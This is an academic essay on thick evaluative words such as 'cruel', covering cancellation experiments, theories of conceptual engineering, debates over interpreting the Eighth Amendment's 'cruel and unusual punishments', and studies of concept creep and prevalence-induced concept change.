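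The study used six negative thick words, including "cruel", "rude" and "selfish", and six positive ones, including "courageous", "friendly" and "honest". Some participants saw them applied to a person's character and others to her behavior. For comparison, other groups rated entailments, conversational implicatures that arise in most contexts, and conversational implicatures that depend on a particular context.

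| What the speaker took back | Average rating |
|---|---|
| An entailment, such as that a couch is a piece of furniture | 7.33 |
| The evaluation in a negative word about behavior | 7.29 |
| The evaluation in a negative word about character | 7.21 |
| The evaluation in a positive word about character | 6.22 |
| The evaluation in a positive word about behavior | 5.98 |
| A common implicature, such as that someone who ate some cookies didn't eat them all | 3.04 |
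| An implicature of one context, such as that we should buy chocolate that is good value | 2.70 |

If the evaluations were ordinary conversational implicatures, the ratings for thick words should have been close to 3, but they were much higher. Willemsen and Reuter had also predicted that, on the meaning account, thick words would be rated like entailments. Positive and negative words together scored slightly but significantly lower than entailments, while negative words alone did not differ significantly from them. Willemsen and Reuter conclude that the results favor the meaning account, though not completely.

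The small differences at the top of the table are hard to interpret. Scores for the entailments varied from 6.10 for a sentence about a lake to 8.14 for one about a widow. "Cruel", applied to behavior, scored 8.05, and "honest" only 5.12. The experimenters also left out words connected with religion and sexual morality, because many people reject the evaluations in them. So the study didn't include "chaste" or "lewd", the words on which the accounts differ most clearly.

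### Why a failed cancellation does not locate the evaluation

The more serious problem is that people can't directly cancel presuppositions either. "Anna regrets joining the party, but I'm not saying that she joined" sounds close to a contradiction, yet on the standard view the speaker presupposes that Anna joined and doesn't state it. Similarly, in "Shaq is tall but agile, and there's nothing surprising about that combination", "but" suggests a contrast that is odd to take back at once. Yet most linguists and philosophers think the sentence would be true in exactly the same circumstances with "and" in place of "but". Grice called this suggestion a *conventional implicature* because it comes from the conventional meaning of "but".

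So when people reject "Amy is rude, but I'm not saying anything negative," this is evidence against an ordinary conversational implicature, but not evidence that the speaker *stated* something negative. Willemsen and Reuter acknowledge that the evaluation might still be a presupposition or a conventional implicature. Their experiment would have been more informative if it had also included sentences like the one about Anna, to see whether people rate thick words more like presuppositions or entailments.

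The use account can also explain why people can't directly cancel the evaluation. Väyrynen attributes this to how regularly the evaluation accompanies the word. If nearly everyone who says "rude" disapproves, a speaker who uses the word and immediately disowns the disapproval seems to be withdrawing something she meant to convey. The indirect examples, such as the disappointed carnival-goer, would be a better test of his account against the meaning account.

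Cepollaro makes a related point in her commentary on Willemsen's *Metaethics and Experimental Philosophy*. Defenders of the meaning account can say the evaluation was hard to cancel because it is part of the meaning, and that some participants read the odd sentences non-literally. Their opponents can say it was easier to cancel than an entailment because it isn't part of the meaning, and that habit made it hard to ignore. Each side would need independent evidence for its extra explanation.

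The same test gives a surprising result for reasons to act. Willemsen and Judith Martens asked people about a speaker who calls what Jim did cruel but adds that she isn't saying he should have acted differently. For every thick word they tried, the contradiction ratings were below the midpoint and below those for conversational implicatures. These ratings are compatible with a link between "cruel" and reasons, because Jim may have had a reason not to be cruel and a stronger reason to go ahead. The speaker can accept the first reason and still deny that he should have acted differently. In another study, when a woman listed considerations for and against an option, participants thought that thick words counted strongly on one side or the other.

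### Why praise is easier to take back than blame

In the cancellation experiment, each negative word had higher contradiction ratings than its positive counterpart. Baumgartner, Willemsen and Reuter (2022), in *The polarity effect of evaluative language*, found the same difference when they varied the kind of sentence and when they tested thin words such as "good" and "bad". The result for thin words makes it harder to draw conclusions about meaning from the ratings. If "good" only evaluates, a speaker who calls an act good and then takes back the praise is left with no claim about the act. Yet people found this less contradictory than calling an act bad and taking back the criticism. A lower rating therefore doesn't show that an evaluation lies outside a word's meaning, unless we also accept that praise lies outside the meaning of "good".

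One explanation is that we can easily think of people who are too honest or too generous, but not of people who are cruel to just the right degree. Willemsen and Reuter doubt that this fully explains the difference, because it also appeared for character, and honesty seems to be a good trait even if honest remarks sometimes do harm. They also suggest that listeners are stricter about negative words because a careless accusation can damage someone's reputation.

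Willemsen, Baumgartner and colleagues (2024) offer a different explanation in *Evaluative Deflation, Social Expectations, and the Zone of Moral Indifference*. They think we can use a positive word without praise, to say that somebody did what we expect of any decent person. We can't use negative words this way, because we don't normally expect people to be a little cruel.

In the first of three experiments, 700 people rated how contradictory it was for a speaker to use a word and then insist that she meant it in a fully neutral way. The average rating for positive thick words was 4.90, near the middle of the scale, but few people chose a rating near the middle. The most common ratings for positive words, thick or thin, were 1 and 9. The experimenters infer that positive words have two uses, one that expresses praise and one that doesn't. The split is hard to explain if everyone was just slightly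 more tolerant of neutral uses of positive words than of negative ones. But it might also mean that people disagreed about whether a speaker can make a word neutral by saying that she means it neutrally.

Their second experiment, with 340 people, supports the claim about expectations. Participants rated how far an act departed from what they would expect, and negative words indicated a larger departure on average (1.66 points from the midpoint, compared with 0.91 for positive words).

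In the third study, 505 people read about behavior described as "friendly" or "compassionate". In one story, Andrew either only returns a colleague's "Good morning" or also smiles and wishes him luck with his presentation, and a bystander calls this friendly. Participants thought that the word expressed less praise, and a less positive attitude, when Andrew only returned the greeting. Willemsen and colleagues admit that this may be because he did less, not because he only met expectations. Even the weaker use may not be neutral. If I call Andrew friendly enough, I don't praise him, but I do say that he met a standard and wasn't rude.

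### "Truly" and "really"

Reuter, Baumgartner and Willemsen (2023), in *Tracing thick and thin concepts through corpora*, looked for evaluative words in a large collection of American English instead of asking people about strange sentences. They wanted to separate evaluative words from words that merely have pleasant or unpleasant associations. Dictionaries that score words for positive and negative feeling can't do this, since one of them gives "sunny" and "honest" the same score.

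Reuter and colleagues chose 45 adjectives: 20 thick, 6 thin, 10 with pleasant or unpleasant associations and 9 purely descriptive. They reasoned that "truly" strengthens an evaluation, so people should say "truly honest" more readily than "truly sunny" or "truly large". They added "really" because it has a similar meaning and is more than ten times as common. They found that both words frequently bring out the evaluation in thick and thin adjectives, a pattern that distinguishes these adjectives from the other two groups. Another study, *Thickness is more than affective valence*, compares thick words with descriptive words of similar valence in English, Dutch and Italian.

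The pattern with "truly" and "really" can help identify words that people regularly use to evaluate, but it doesn't show how those words convey the evaluation. "Truly chaste" could intensify praise that is part of the meaning of "chaste", or praise that everyone has learned to expect from people who use the word.

Weaker praise also would not always mean that people valued something less. Suppose everyone in Andrew's office starts wishing colleagues luck before a presentation. If Willemsen and colleagues are right about expectations, calling someone there "friendly" for doing this may come to express less praise, even though people value friendliness as much as before.

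## What makes a revised concept the same concept

The villagers who have widened "cruel" to cover neglect now condemn neglect the way they once condemned only deliberate torment. They may have kept their grandparents' concept and learned more about what falls under it, or they may have a new concept that uses the same word and evokes the same horror. The difference matters most when someone has made a commitment using the old word. Suppose the grandparents passed a law against treating animals cruelly. A man who forgot his dog for three days has arguably broken that law if the concept is the same, but if it is new, his neighbors would be punishing him for something the law never prohibited.

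Philosophers now call this kind of deliberate revision *conceptual engineering*. *Conceptual Engineering and Conceptual Ethics* (Burgess, Cappelen and Plunkett 2020) describes it as assessing our concepts, proposing better ones and getting people to adopt them. The standard objection comes from P. F. Strawson, who complained in 1963 that replacing an everyday concept with a scientific one changes the subject. He compared it to offering a physiology textbook to someone who says with a sigh that he wishes he understood the human heart.

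People can revise their views about something without changing the subject. McPherson and Plunkett (2021) give the example of Rawls, who revised his views about justice over his lifetime. But it can be hard to tell whether someone has revised a view or changed the subject. If a reformer calls neglect cruel, her supporters will think she has revised her view of cruelty, as Rawls did with justice, while her critics will say she is no longer talking about cruelty.

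### Subject matter that outlasts a word's meaning

Sawyer (2018), in *The Importance of Concepts*, separates a word's linguistic meaning from the concept it expresses. The linguistic meaning is the characterization that speakers would settle on after thorough discussion, given what the most competent of them knew at the time. "Meat" once meant food in general and now means animal flesh, so people now use it to talk about something else. "Whale" once meant, roughly, a very large fish with a blowhole, and now means a very large marine mammal with one. Although perhaps nothing ever fitted the old description, people in both periods were talking about whales, and those who said whales were fish were wrong.

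Sawyer explains this by holding that people have the concept *whale* because they stand in the right relation to a real kind of animal, not because of what they believe about whales. Those beliefs make up their *conception* of whales, and a whole community can have a false conception.

Sawyer's moral example is rape. Many people once denied that a husband could rape his wife, and the linguistic meaning of "rape" has since changed. She holds that such acts were rape all along, and that the people who denied it misunderstood what rape is. If the old word had expressed a different concept, their denial could have been true as they meant it.

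The villagers' grandparents learned "cruel" from examples such as kicking a dog. Perhaps these acts all showed an inexcusable disregard for a creature's suffering. If so, the villagers still condemn the same thing their grandparents did, and neglect was always cruel, even though the grandparents' best description of cruelty included the word "deliberate". The descendants who admire cruelty can have the concept too, but they view what it represents very differently.

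This account works only if there is a property of cruelty. Sawyer acknowledges in a later paper, *Truth and Objectivity in Conceptual Engineering*, that it rests on a realist assumption. She defends the assumption for social kinds, such as class and poverty, by arguing that an entire community can be mistaken about them. She also thinks some form of moral realism is true.

But even a moral realist has to say which property the grandparents' concept represented. A man who kicks a dog for fun is an example of both deliberate torment and inexcusable disregard for suffering. If their concept represented deliberate torment, the villagers now have a different concept. If it represented inexcusable disregard, they have the same concept and have discovered something about cruelty. Biologists can identify one kind of animal that the old whalers kept meeting, but it is much less clear that anything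 singles out one of these properties as cruelty, especially if cruel acts share no non-evaluative pattern. So Sawyer explains what it would take for the concept to stay the same, but the villagers would have to settle what cruelty is before they could tell whether it had.

In *Sameness of Subject Matter in Conceptual Amelioration*, Mamin (2025) objects that even the difference between "meat" and "whale" depends on people's interests. If vegetarians campaigned to make "meat" mean food in general again and butchers resisted, explaining that the two sides used the word differently would not end the argument. Sawyer could answer that the two sides are arguing about what "meat" should mean, not about meat.

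In Mamin's own view, concepts are ways of thinking, so every revision replaces one concept with another. People can still take the old and new concepts to refer to the same thing, which they identify using the new concept. So we can say that our ancestors, who denied that husbands can rape their wives, were talking about rape and were wrong about it. But a later society that returned to this denial could say the same about us. We would need a further reason to say that our concept is better than theirs.

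### What the concept is for

In *How Not to Change the Subject*, Sally Haslanger (2020) holds that a concept can survive a change in what it covers. She takes a concept's content to be a division of all possible things into those that fall under it and those that don't. We can come to understand the same division better, for example by learning that poverty takes different forms in old age and in childhood. We can also change the division itself, which she calls *semantic amelioration*. One objection is that a concept has its content essentially, so a different division means a different concept.

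Haslanger replies that the concept's function is what matters. If a concept's present content prevents it from serving its function, it may be reasonable to change the content and keep the concept. Her example is marriage, which she thinks helps a society manage intimacy and childrearing. As more people came to see same-sex couples as living married lives, excluding these couples from legal marriage interfered with that function.

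One function of *cruel* may be to identify treatment that a community has to restrain because the victims can't protect themselves. A forgotten dog needs that protection too, so extending the concept to neglect serves this function. There is good reason to keep the condemnation, because it is part of how the concept works. The descendants who admire cruelty may have lost the concept even if they call the same acts cruel, because they no longer use it to restrain anybody.

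*How Not to Not Change the Subject*, a reply to Haslanger, raises a serious objection. If the function of *marriage* was always to capture a certain intimate relationship between two people, Haslanger has to explain why the concept excluded same-sex couples in the United States, who had such relationships long before they gained the right to marry throughout the country in 2015. If its function was different then, she should say that a new concept has replaced it.

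The same paper offers a repair, based on Amie Thomasson's idea that a concept has a *proper* function, which is what it does best and the reason people kept it. On this view, a concept can lose an accidental function and remain the same concept, and excluding same-sex couples was only an accidental function of *marriage*.

The repair works only if we can tell which functions are proper. Opponents of same-sex marriage thought the whole point of marriage was to unite a man and a woman, and the reasons people kept the concept for so long may not prove them wrong. Similarly, a villager could say that people always used "cruel" to condemn malice, and that the forgetful man has none. Haslanger could argue that protecting animals is a better use for the concept. That may well be true, but it would be a reason to revise the concept and wouldn't show that the concept has stayed the same.

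Many concepts also have several functions. Van de Poel (2025), in *The distinction between generic and specific concepts*, thinks we can redesign a concept only if we have a clear account of what it is for. *Control*, as engineers apply it to self-driving cars, has the fairly definite functions of reducing risk and deciding who is responsible. Concepts such as *freedom* and *responsibility* have different functions in different practices, and van de Poel doubts that anyone can redesign them in the same way.

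*Cruel* looks more like *freedom*. Judges have used it to decide who may get a divorce, inspectors use it to decide when to take away a horse, and parents use it to teach children not to mock each other. A revision could help with one of these tasks and hinder another. If neglect counts as cruel, inspectors may protect more horses, but the word becomes less useful for warning people about someone who enjoys causing pain.

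Haslanger has since suggested a looser kind of continuity. *Amelioration as Course Correction* (Haslanger and Yablo 2022) compares words to songs, which can change over time. It adds that there must be "guard rails", but in the villagers' case it is difficult to decide where to put them.

### Reference that does not depend on a description

Reiland (2023), in *Meaning change*, defends a different, *minimalist* view, on which understanding a word such as "water" requires only grasping that it refers to water, not having any descriptive information about water. The meaning of the word directs speakers to a concept, and everything else they associate with water belongs to the concept or to their beliefs.

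On this view, a word can keep its meaning through large changes in what people apply it to. A salad used to be a cold dish made mostly of leaves, and now there are warm salads with hardly any. What a salad is depends on how we classify food, so the conditions for being one have changed, whereas with whales only people's beliefs have changed. Yet the word "salad" still refers to salad, and we can truthfully say that a nineteenth-century cook made one.

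Reiland treats *murder* and *rape* as thick moral concepts and thinks that both acts are wrong by conceptual necessity. If we decide that a killing was not wrong, we stop calling it murder. The conditions for an act to be rape therefore can't change while the word keeps its ordinary moral meaning, and people who denied that there was rape within marriage were mistaken. Reiland adds that anyone who rejects this treatment of *rape* can treat it like *salad*.

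*Cruel* could be like *murder* or like *salad*. If it is like *murder*, then either neglect was always cruel or it still isn't, and the descendants who admire cruelty are contradicting themselves, as they are on Elstein and Hurka's account. If it is like *salad*, the villagers have changed what it takes to be cruel but are still talking about cruelty.

But this second kind of continuity doesn't give people what they wanted. Reiland mentions that Delia Belleri and Tim Sundell have objected to a similar view on this ground. People who worry that a reformer has changed the subject usually mean that she has changed the conditions under which the word applies. The man accused of neglect will not be reassured to hear that "cruel" still refers to cruelty, because he wants to know whether the law his grandparents passed prohibits what he did.

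### A stable normative role

If the villagers want above all to keep their condemnation, perhaps they should look for continuity in how they use the concept to guide and judge conduct. Eklund calls this a concept's *normative role*, meaning whatever distinguishes the use of a normative word from the use of other words. The role of "ought", for example, includes its connection with deciding what to do. According to *Review of “Choosing Normative Concepts”*, which discusses his 2017 book, Eklund thinks a word is normative because its meaning includes a normative use. The rival view that a normative word must stand for a normative property has trouble with "lewd", because people who see nothing wrong with lewdness will deny that there is a normative property for the word to stand for.

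A thin concept can plausibly remain the same concept by keeping the same role. If two communities both use "ought" to settle what to do but apply it to different acts, they seem to disagree about how to live. Some realists go further and hold that concepts with the same normative role must refer to the same property, so the two communities cannot both be right. Eklund argues that the most ambitious kind of realist is committed to this. McPherson replies in *Ardent Realism without Referential Normativity* that accepting such a theory of reference would not help secure that kind of realism.

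A thick concept needs more than a stable normative role to remain the same concept. People use "cruel", "greedy" and "treacherous" to condemn, yet these words express different concepts. If the villagers began to apply "cruel" to misers instead, with all the same horror, the word would have much the same role, but hardly anybody would say they still had the concept of cruelty. One could describe the role more precisely by including the protection owed to victims of cruelty, but this would bring back part of the description. Eklund, too, treats the description as part of what "lewd" means.

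Eklund, in *Conceptual Engineering in Philosophy*, calls change of topic a "non-issue". He prefers to count concepts strictly, so that most revisions are replacements, but he thinks nothing important depends on whether we count them strictly or loosely. Staying on the old topic matters only if one of our purposes is to say something about it, and sometimes it may be better to leave it. Eklund suggests, for example, that "chaste" might be defective because people who use it presuppose false moral beliefs.

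This is good advice for villagers deciding how to talk from now on. If neglect deserves condemnation, they can condemn it with the old concept or a new one. The advice does not help a judge, who has to apply the law the grandparents made and can't choose a better topic.

### "Cruel and unusual punishments"

American judges have had this job since 1791, when the Eighth Amendment became part of the Constitution. It forbids "cruel and unusual punishments" but doesn't list any. In 1789 Congressman Samuel Livermore objected that "villains often deserve whipping, and perhaps having their ears cut off", and asked whether the country would in future have to give up such punishments because they were cruel. So Livermore thought a punishment could be both cruel and deserved, and he worried that later generations would use the clause against practices his own generation accepted. In 1790, for example,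 Congress prescribed whipping for theft and death for forging public securities.

The best-known statement of how the clause could develop is in *Trop v. Dulles* (1958). Albert Trop, an American soldier, escaped from a military stockade in Casablanca in 1944 and was gone for less than a day. A court-martial convicted him of desertion. When he applied for a passport eight years later, he learned that he had lost his citizenship because of the conviction.

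The Supreme Court decided in Trop's favor by five votes to four. Chief Justice Earl Warren, writing for four of the five, said that the Eighth Amendment must draw its meaning from "the evolving standards of decency that mark the progress of a maturing society". Losing his citizenship had caused Trop no physical pain, but it could leave him without a country to protect him. Warren noted that almost all civilized nations refused to impose statelessness as a punishment. He also said that the death penalty did not violate the constitutional concept of cruelty while people still widely accepted it.

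Later judges looked for evidence of current standards in state laws. In 1989 the Court allowed states to execute people for murders committed at sixteen or seventeen. It reversed itself in *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), partly because thirty states by then prohibited such executions, including those with no death penalty.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin also thought that judges could condemn punishments that people accepted in 1791, but for a different reason. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), he distinguished the *concept* of cruelty or fairness from particular *conceptions* of it. In his example, a father tells his children not to treat others unfairly. He has some examples in mind, but he also expects them to apply the instruction to situations he hasn't thought of. If one of them later convinces him that something he considered fair is unfair, he will agree that his instruction prohibited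 it all along, because he wanted them to be fair rather than to follow his own conception of fairness.

Dworkin interpreted the Eighth Amendment in the same way. The framers approved of hanging, but they enacted a ban on cruelty. Whether hanging is cruel is a moral question that their approval can't settle. If they had wanted to prohibit only what people in 1791 considered cruel, they could have said so.

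Originalists hold that the meaning of the Constitution was fixed when it became law. Justice Antonin Scalia, replying to Dworkin in *A Matter of Interpretation* (1997), agreed that the clause states something abstract, but he took this to be the moral assessment of the society that adopted it. On his reading, "cruel" meant "what we consider cruel today", where "today" was 1791. He argued that a constitution is supposed to protect people from a future, more brutal generation, and a standard that changes with opinion can't do that. He could also point to the Fifth Amendment, which became law on the same day and sets out a procedure for trying capital crimes, so the people who adopted both amendments presumably did not think they were abolishing the death penalty.

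The three readings differ in what they hold fixed:

| Reading | What stays fixed | What can change | Verdict on whipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dworkin | The ban on what is really cruel | Judges' conceptions of cruelty | Cruel if the best conception says so, whatever people thought in 1791 |
| Warren | The ban on what offends society's standards of decency | Those standards | Cruel once society no longer accepts it |
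| Scalia | The standards of 1791 | The punishments that judges test against them | Not cruel, since people accepted it in 1791 |

The negative value of "cruel" is secure because the law prohibits cruel punishments. Nobody in this dispute suggests dropping that ban, and the three readings differ only on what it covers.

Scalia's worry about a more brutal generation is a stronger objection to Warren than to Dworkin. If Americans came to admire harshness and most states brought back branding, a judge who followed current standards would seem to have no ground for stopping the states. On Dworkin's reading, branding would still be cruel. But Dworkin has to trust judges to find the best conception of cruelty. Judges can get this wrong, and voters can't easily remove them.

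The originalist reading has difficulties too. Scalia admitted in 1989 that he could not imagine upholding a law that imposed flogging, although he later took this back. And because the standards of 1791 do not list every punishment, a modern judge may have to decide whether decades of solitary confinement would have counted as cruel by those standards. If McDowell is right about outsiders, she can do this only by imagining herself into the outlook of people who thought that some villains deserved to have their ears cut off.

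A theory of concepts could not settle this dispute alone. Dworkin's reading is close to Sawyer's account, since both allow a community to share a concept with its ancestors while correcting the ancestors' conception of it. But Scalia could accept everything Sawyer says about the concept *cruel*, agree that whipping was always cruel, and still hold that the people who adopted the Amendment prohibited only what they themselves regarded as cruel. Even if the concept stays the same, the people who made a rule with it may not have left later generations free to apply it according to their own judgment.

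### Negotiating over the word "torture"

Two people may agree on all the relevant facts and still disagree about whether a thick word applies, because they use different criteria for it. David Plunkett and Tim Sundell argued in 2013 that such people need not be talking past each other. They may be engaged in a *metalinguistic negotiation*, in which each uses a word in a certain way to persuade the other that it should be used that way. In an example Plunkett and Sundell borrow from Peter Ludlow, sports fans argue about whether the racehorse Secretariat was one of the greatest athletes of the twentieth century. They agree about every race he won but disagree about whether to use "athlete" for horses, and they care because it is an honor to be listed among the greatest athletes.

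A dispute about "torture" could work the same way. The 1984 United Nations convention defines torture as severe physical or mental suffering that officials intentionally inflict, or allow others to inflict, for purposes such as getting information. A 2002 United States Justice Department memorandum set a much higher threshold for physical pain, which had to be as intense as that of a serious injury such as organ failure.

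Suppose two officials agree about exactly what waterboarding does. The prisoner feels that he is drowning and panics, but usually suffers no lasting physical injury. The first official follows the convention's definition of torture and says that this is torture, while the second follows the memorandum's and says that it isn't. If each uses the word "torture" as his definition specifies, both statements may be true.

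Plunkett and Sundell would say that the officials still disagree about how to use the word. This is worth arguing about, because treaties and criminal laws forbid torture absolutely, and most people are ashamed to defend it. Both officials assume that the word has this role and are arguing about which acts it should cover. A persuasive definition can have the same aim, but here neither official needs to hide what he is doing, and each can give reasons.

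Sawyer could instead say that the officials share the concept *torture* but have rival conceptions of it, in which case one of them is wrong about what torture is. Most participants would probably see it that way. A lawyer for the prisoner would say that her client suffered torture, and that this would be true even if English had no word for it.

An agreement about words also doesn't seem to establish what the lawyer wants to prove. Eklund raises a similar worry about revised words in general, using the old joke that calling a dog's tail a leg doesn't give the dog five legs. If the lawyer persuades everyone to use "torture" more broadly, her client will have suffered torture in the new sense, but she wanted to show that he suffered what the United States had promised not to inflict when it joined the convention in 1994.

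Plunkett and Sundell can reply that people often don't know what kind of dispute they are having, and that an argument about a word is seldom only about a word. A test that Eklund takes from the philosopher David Chalmers supports the second point. The test is whether the two officials would still disagree if they couldn't use the word "torture". They can describe the water, the panic and the recovery in full and agree on all of it, but the first will still say that nobody may do this to a prisoner, while the second will say that it is sometimes permissible.

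## How changes in evaluative words and judgments have been measured

The two officials both assume that people will condemn whatever the word "torture" covers. If they are right, widening the definition would lead people to condemn more acts. But the condemnation might also weaken as the word comes to cover milder acts, and nobody can find out which happens just by thinking about the concept. Psychologists and linguists have looked for evidence in texts written over several decades and in experiments that change what people see or read.

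### Concept creep

In 2016 the psychologist Nick Haslam argued that psychologists' concepts of harm had been expanding for decades, which he called "concept creep". In his view, concepts such as abuse, bullying and trauma had come to cover new kinds of cases and milder ones. "Child abuse" once meant mainly physical and sexual abuse, and later came to include emotional abuse and neglect. Early bullying researchers studied children who repeatedly and deliberately tormented a weaker child. Later researchers applied the word to adults at work, and some no longer required the behavior to be repeated or intended. The villagers did something similar when they dropped "deliberate" from their criteria for cruelty.

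Vylomova, Murphy and Haslam (2019), in *Evaluation of Semantic Change of Harm-Related Concepts in Psychology*, tested the claim on abstracts of psychology articles from 1980 to 2019. They used computer models that represent a word by the words it tends to appear with, so the representation changes when those words change. They studied "addiction", "bullying", "harassment", "prejudice" and "trauma", and found signs of broadening in several of them.

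Vylomova and colleagues found that "addiction" had expanded from physiological dependence on a substance to include psychological dependence on gaming and the internet. "Harassment" and "trauma" had shifted toward more psychological meanings. "Bullying" had become more closely connected with victims and had spread to new settings such as workplaces. *Semantic changes in harm-related concepts in English*, a later study of psychology texts from 1970 to 2017, found that most of the harm concepts it examined had become both broader and milder.

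Some of these apparent changes of criteria may be corrections. Suppose psychologists had always taken addiction to be a loss of control over a habit, and then discovered that some gamers lose control as drinkers do. They would have corrected their view of gaming without changing their criteria for addiction. But if they had taken addiction to be the body's dependence on a drug, they would have had to change the criteria before they could call anyone addicted to games. Abstracts would contain the phrase "gaming addiction" in both cases, so the phrase alone doesn't show whether the criteria changed.

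It is also possible that everyone would have agreed in 1980 that a manager can bully a clerk, and that psychologists hadn't studied offices yet. To tell these explanations apart, one would have to look at how people defended the new uses at the time and whether they said that earlier writers had been wrong.

### What the text measures pick up

In *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications*, Baes, Haslam and Vylomova (2024) measure three kinds of change separately. A word's *breadth* is the diversity of the contexts in which it appears. Its *sentiment* is how positive or negative the words around it are. Its *intensity* is how emotionally arousing those words are, or how often people strengthen the word with an intensifier such as "extremely". These can change in different directions. For example, "awesome" has become broader and more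 positive but less intense, now that people use it to describe ordinary things.

Baes and her colleagues tested their measures on "mental health" and "mental illness", not on abuse or bullying, in texts from 1970 to 2016. For comparison, they also measured "perception", which isn't a word for harm, and its meaning broadened about as much. A rise in breadth may therefore show only that the texts have become more varied, so without such a comparison it is weak evidence of concept creep.

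Breadth is also different from extension. Suppose the villagers had a newspaper in which "cruel" first appeared near words for dogs and kicking. After the discovery about crabs, it would also appear near words for pots and boiling water, so its breadth would rise although its extension had not changed. A generation later, when people began to call neglect cruel, both its breadth and its extension would grow. Its breadth might rise again if the paper began to publish film reviews that described endings as cruel.

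In *Threshold-Calibrated Word Sense Disambiguation*, Baes and Haslam (2026) examined 109,940 uses of "schizophrenia" in American news media from 1985 to 2025. The contexts of the word became more diverse, but the shares of its senses did not shift. If Baes and Haslam had measured only the breadth of contexts, they might have concluded that journalists had begun to use the word in a new way.

Intensity is just as easy to misread, because it is an average over all the uses of a word. Suppose that in 1980, 80 of every 100 articles about abuse concern severe cases, with an intensity of 8, and 20 concern mild ones, with an intensity of 4. The average is 7.2. If the articles later divide equally between severe and mild cases, the average falls to 6, even if people feel the same about each kind of case. A finding that a concept has become "milder" therefore doesn't show that people condemn abuse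 less. It also doesn't show whether the old condemnation has carried over to the mild cases, as someone who wanted to extend the word would hope.

Sentiment mostly reflects what people are writing about rather than how they evaluate it. Suppose one writer says "A kind teacher helped her recover from the abuse" and another says "The abuse left her frightened, alone and in pain". On a scale from 1 (very unpleasant) to 9 (very pleasant), people might rate "kind" 8, "helped" 7 and "recover" 6, but "frightened" 2, "alone" 3 and "pain" 1. Leaving out neutral words, the average sentiment around "abuse" would be 7 in the first sentence and 2 in the second, yet both writers plainly think that abuse is bad. If newspapers began to publish more stories about recovery, the sentiment around the word would rise while its valence stayed the same. Baes and colleagues acknowledge that averaging the sentiment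 of the context misses what the word itself contributes.

A complete reversal would probably still be visible. When the villagers' descendants come to admire cruelty, they will presumably write "cruel and magnificent" more often than "cruel and disgusting". *Improving Interpretability of Lexical Semantic Change with Neurobiological Features* (2026) contains a real example of a reversal, though one in which the description changed too. It compared the 1910s with the 2000s and scored each word separately for change on positive and on negative features. Of the words known to have improved, "terrific" had the largest positive change. The word once described things that cause terror, but it hardly does so any more and is now mainly a word of praise.

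The same study ranked "abuse", "addiction", "harassment" and "trauma" relatively high for change in a negative direction. This is compatible with the finding that most harm concepts have become milder, because the periods and texts were different, and because a word can come to appear among words that are more unpleasant but less intense. "Sad" and "lonely", for example, are unpleasant but calmer than "murder". The ranking is poor evidence that people condemn these things more strongly than they used to, because about three-quarters of all the words in the study moved in a negative direction. And if "trauma" once appeared mostly in surgeons' reports and now appears in accounts of suffering, that alone could change its score.

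It would be better to have people read passages from each decade and judge whether the writer condemns the act, and how strongly. They could compare passages about similar acts, such as a parent ignoring a crying child, that do and don't use the word "abuse". That would be slow, but it would separate the writer's view of the act from the subject of the article.

### When unethical proposals become rare

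Texts can show that a word has spread, but they seldom show why. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) proposed that people expand a concept when its clear cases become rare, and they took no position on whether such expansions are good or bad.

In their first experiment, 21 students saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, in shades from very purple to very blue, and said whether each was blue. For some of the students, blue dots became rarer after the first 200. These students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue, while the other students' judgments did not change. In later experiments, the effect persisted when the experimenters warned people that blue dots would become rarer, and when they told people to be consistent and paid them for it. When blue dots became more common instead, people called fewer of the ambiguous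 dots blue.

The last of the seven experiments concerned ethics. Levari and colleagues wrote short proposals for scientific studies and had 361 people rate whether researchers should be allowed to carry them out. They used the ratings to select 113 ethical, 80 ambiguous and 80 unethical proposals. In one ethical proposal, participants would list cities they would like to visit. In an ambiguous one, researchers would give people a plant that causes itching, present it as a remedy for itching, and record their reactions. In an unethical one, researchers would ask people to lick frozen human feces.

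In one study, 84 Harvard students played members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 proposals each. For half the students, a third of the proposals were unethical throughout. For the others, the share was a third for the first 96 proposals and then fell in steps to about 4 percent, or roughly three of the last 72. By the end, students in this second group were more likely to reject ambiguous proposals than at the start, while students in the first group were not.

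Levari and colleagues report a coefficient of 5.10, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 3.09 to 7.10. It measures the interaction between the group, the point in the session and the proposal's rating in a statistical model of whether a student rejects a proposal. It is good evidence that the two groups changed differently, but it does not mean that students rejected 5 percent more proposals, or five times as many.

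The students pressed a key to "approve" or "reject" each proposal rather than sorting the proposals into "ethical" and "unethical", so the results could not separate coverage from evaluation. A student who rejected the itching plant may have disapproved of it as strongly as she had of worse proposals an hour earlier, or may have thought it only just bad enough to stop. She may also have felt that a member of an ethics board should reject a proposal occasionally.

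It is also unclear what kind of revision this would be, because the students would have pressed the same keys under either of two explanations. They learned no new facts about itching, but after a run of harmless proposals they may have paid more attention to the discomfort and the lie and noticed a wrong they had missed before, which would be a correction. Or they may have lowered the amount of harm that a proposal must involve to count as unethical, which would be a change of criteria.

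### A new standard or a passing contrast

The students may not have revised anything for longer than a few minutes. Robert Wilson suggested in 2018 that each judgment depends partly on the ones just before it. Devine, Neumann and colleagues (2020), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Older Adults*, set out his model, which in the ethics task amounts to this:

log-odds of rejecting = β₀ + β_f f + β_F F + β_C C

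Here *f* is how unethical the present proposal is, *F* is a weighted sum of how unethical the earlier proposals were, and *C* is a weighted sum of the person's earlier responses. Both sums give the most weight to the most recent ones. β₀ is the person's general tendency to reject, and the other β terms are the strengths of these influences. Earlier proposals work by contrast, so the itching plant looks worse after ten harmless ones. Earlier responses have the opposite effect, because someone who has just approved ten proposals tends to approve the next. If the contrast is stronger, the person rejects more of the ambiguous proposals.

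According to Wilson, these influences operate all the time, even when the share of unethical proposals doesn't change. A student could therefore reject the itching-plant proposal without adopting a stricter standard, and she might approve a similar proposal again after seeing a few appalling ones.

Devine and colleagues repeated the dots and ethics tasks with 60 adults aged 18 to 35 and 60 adults over 60. The older adults showed less of the effect in both tasks, perhaps in part because they were more inclined to repeat their previous response. They have also lived long enough to see real social problems become rarer, so the results for students may exaggerate how much this process contributes to concept creep.

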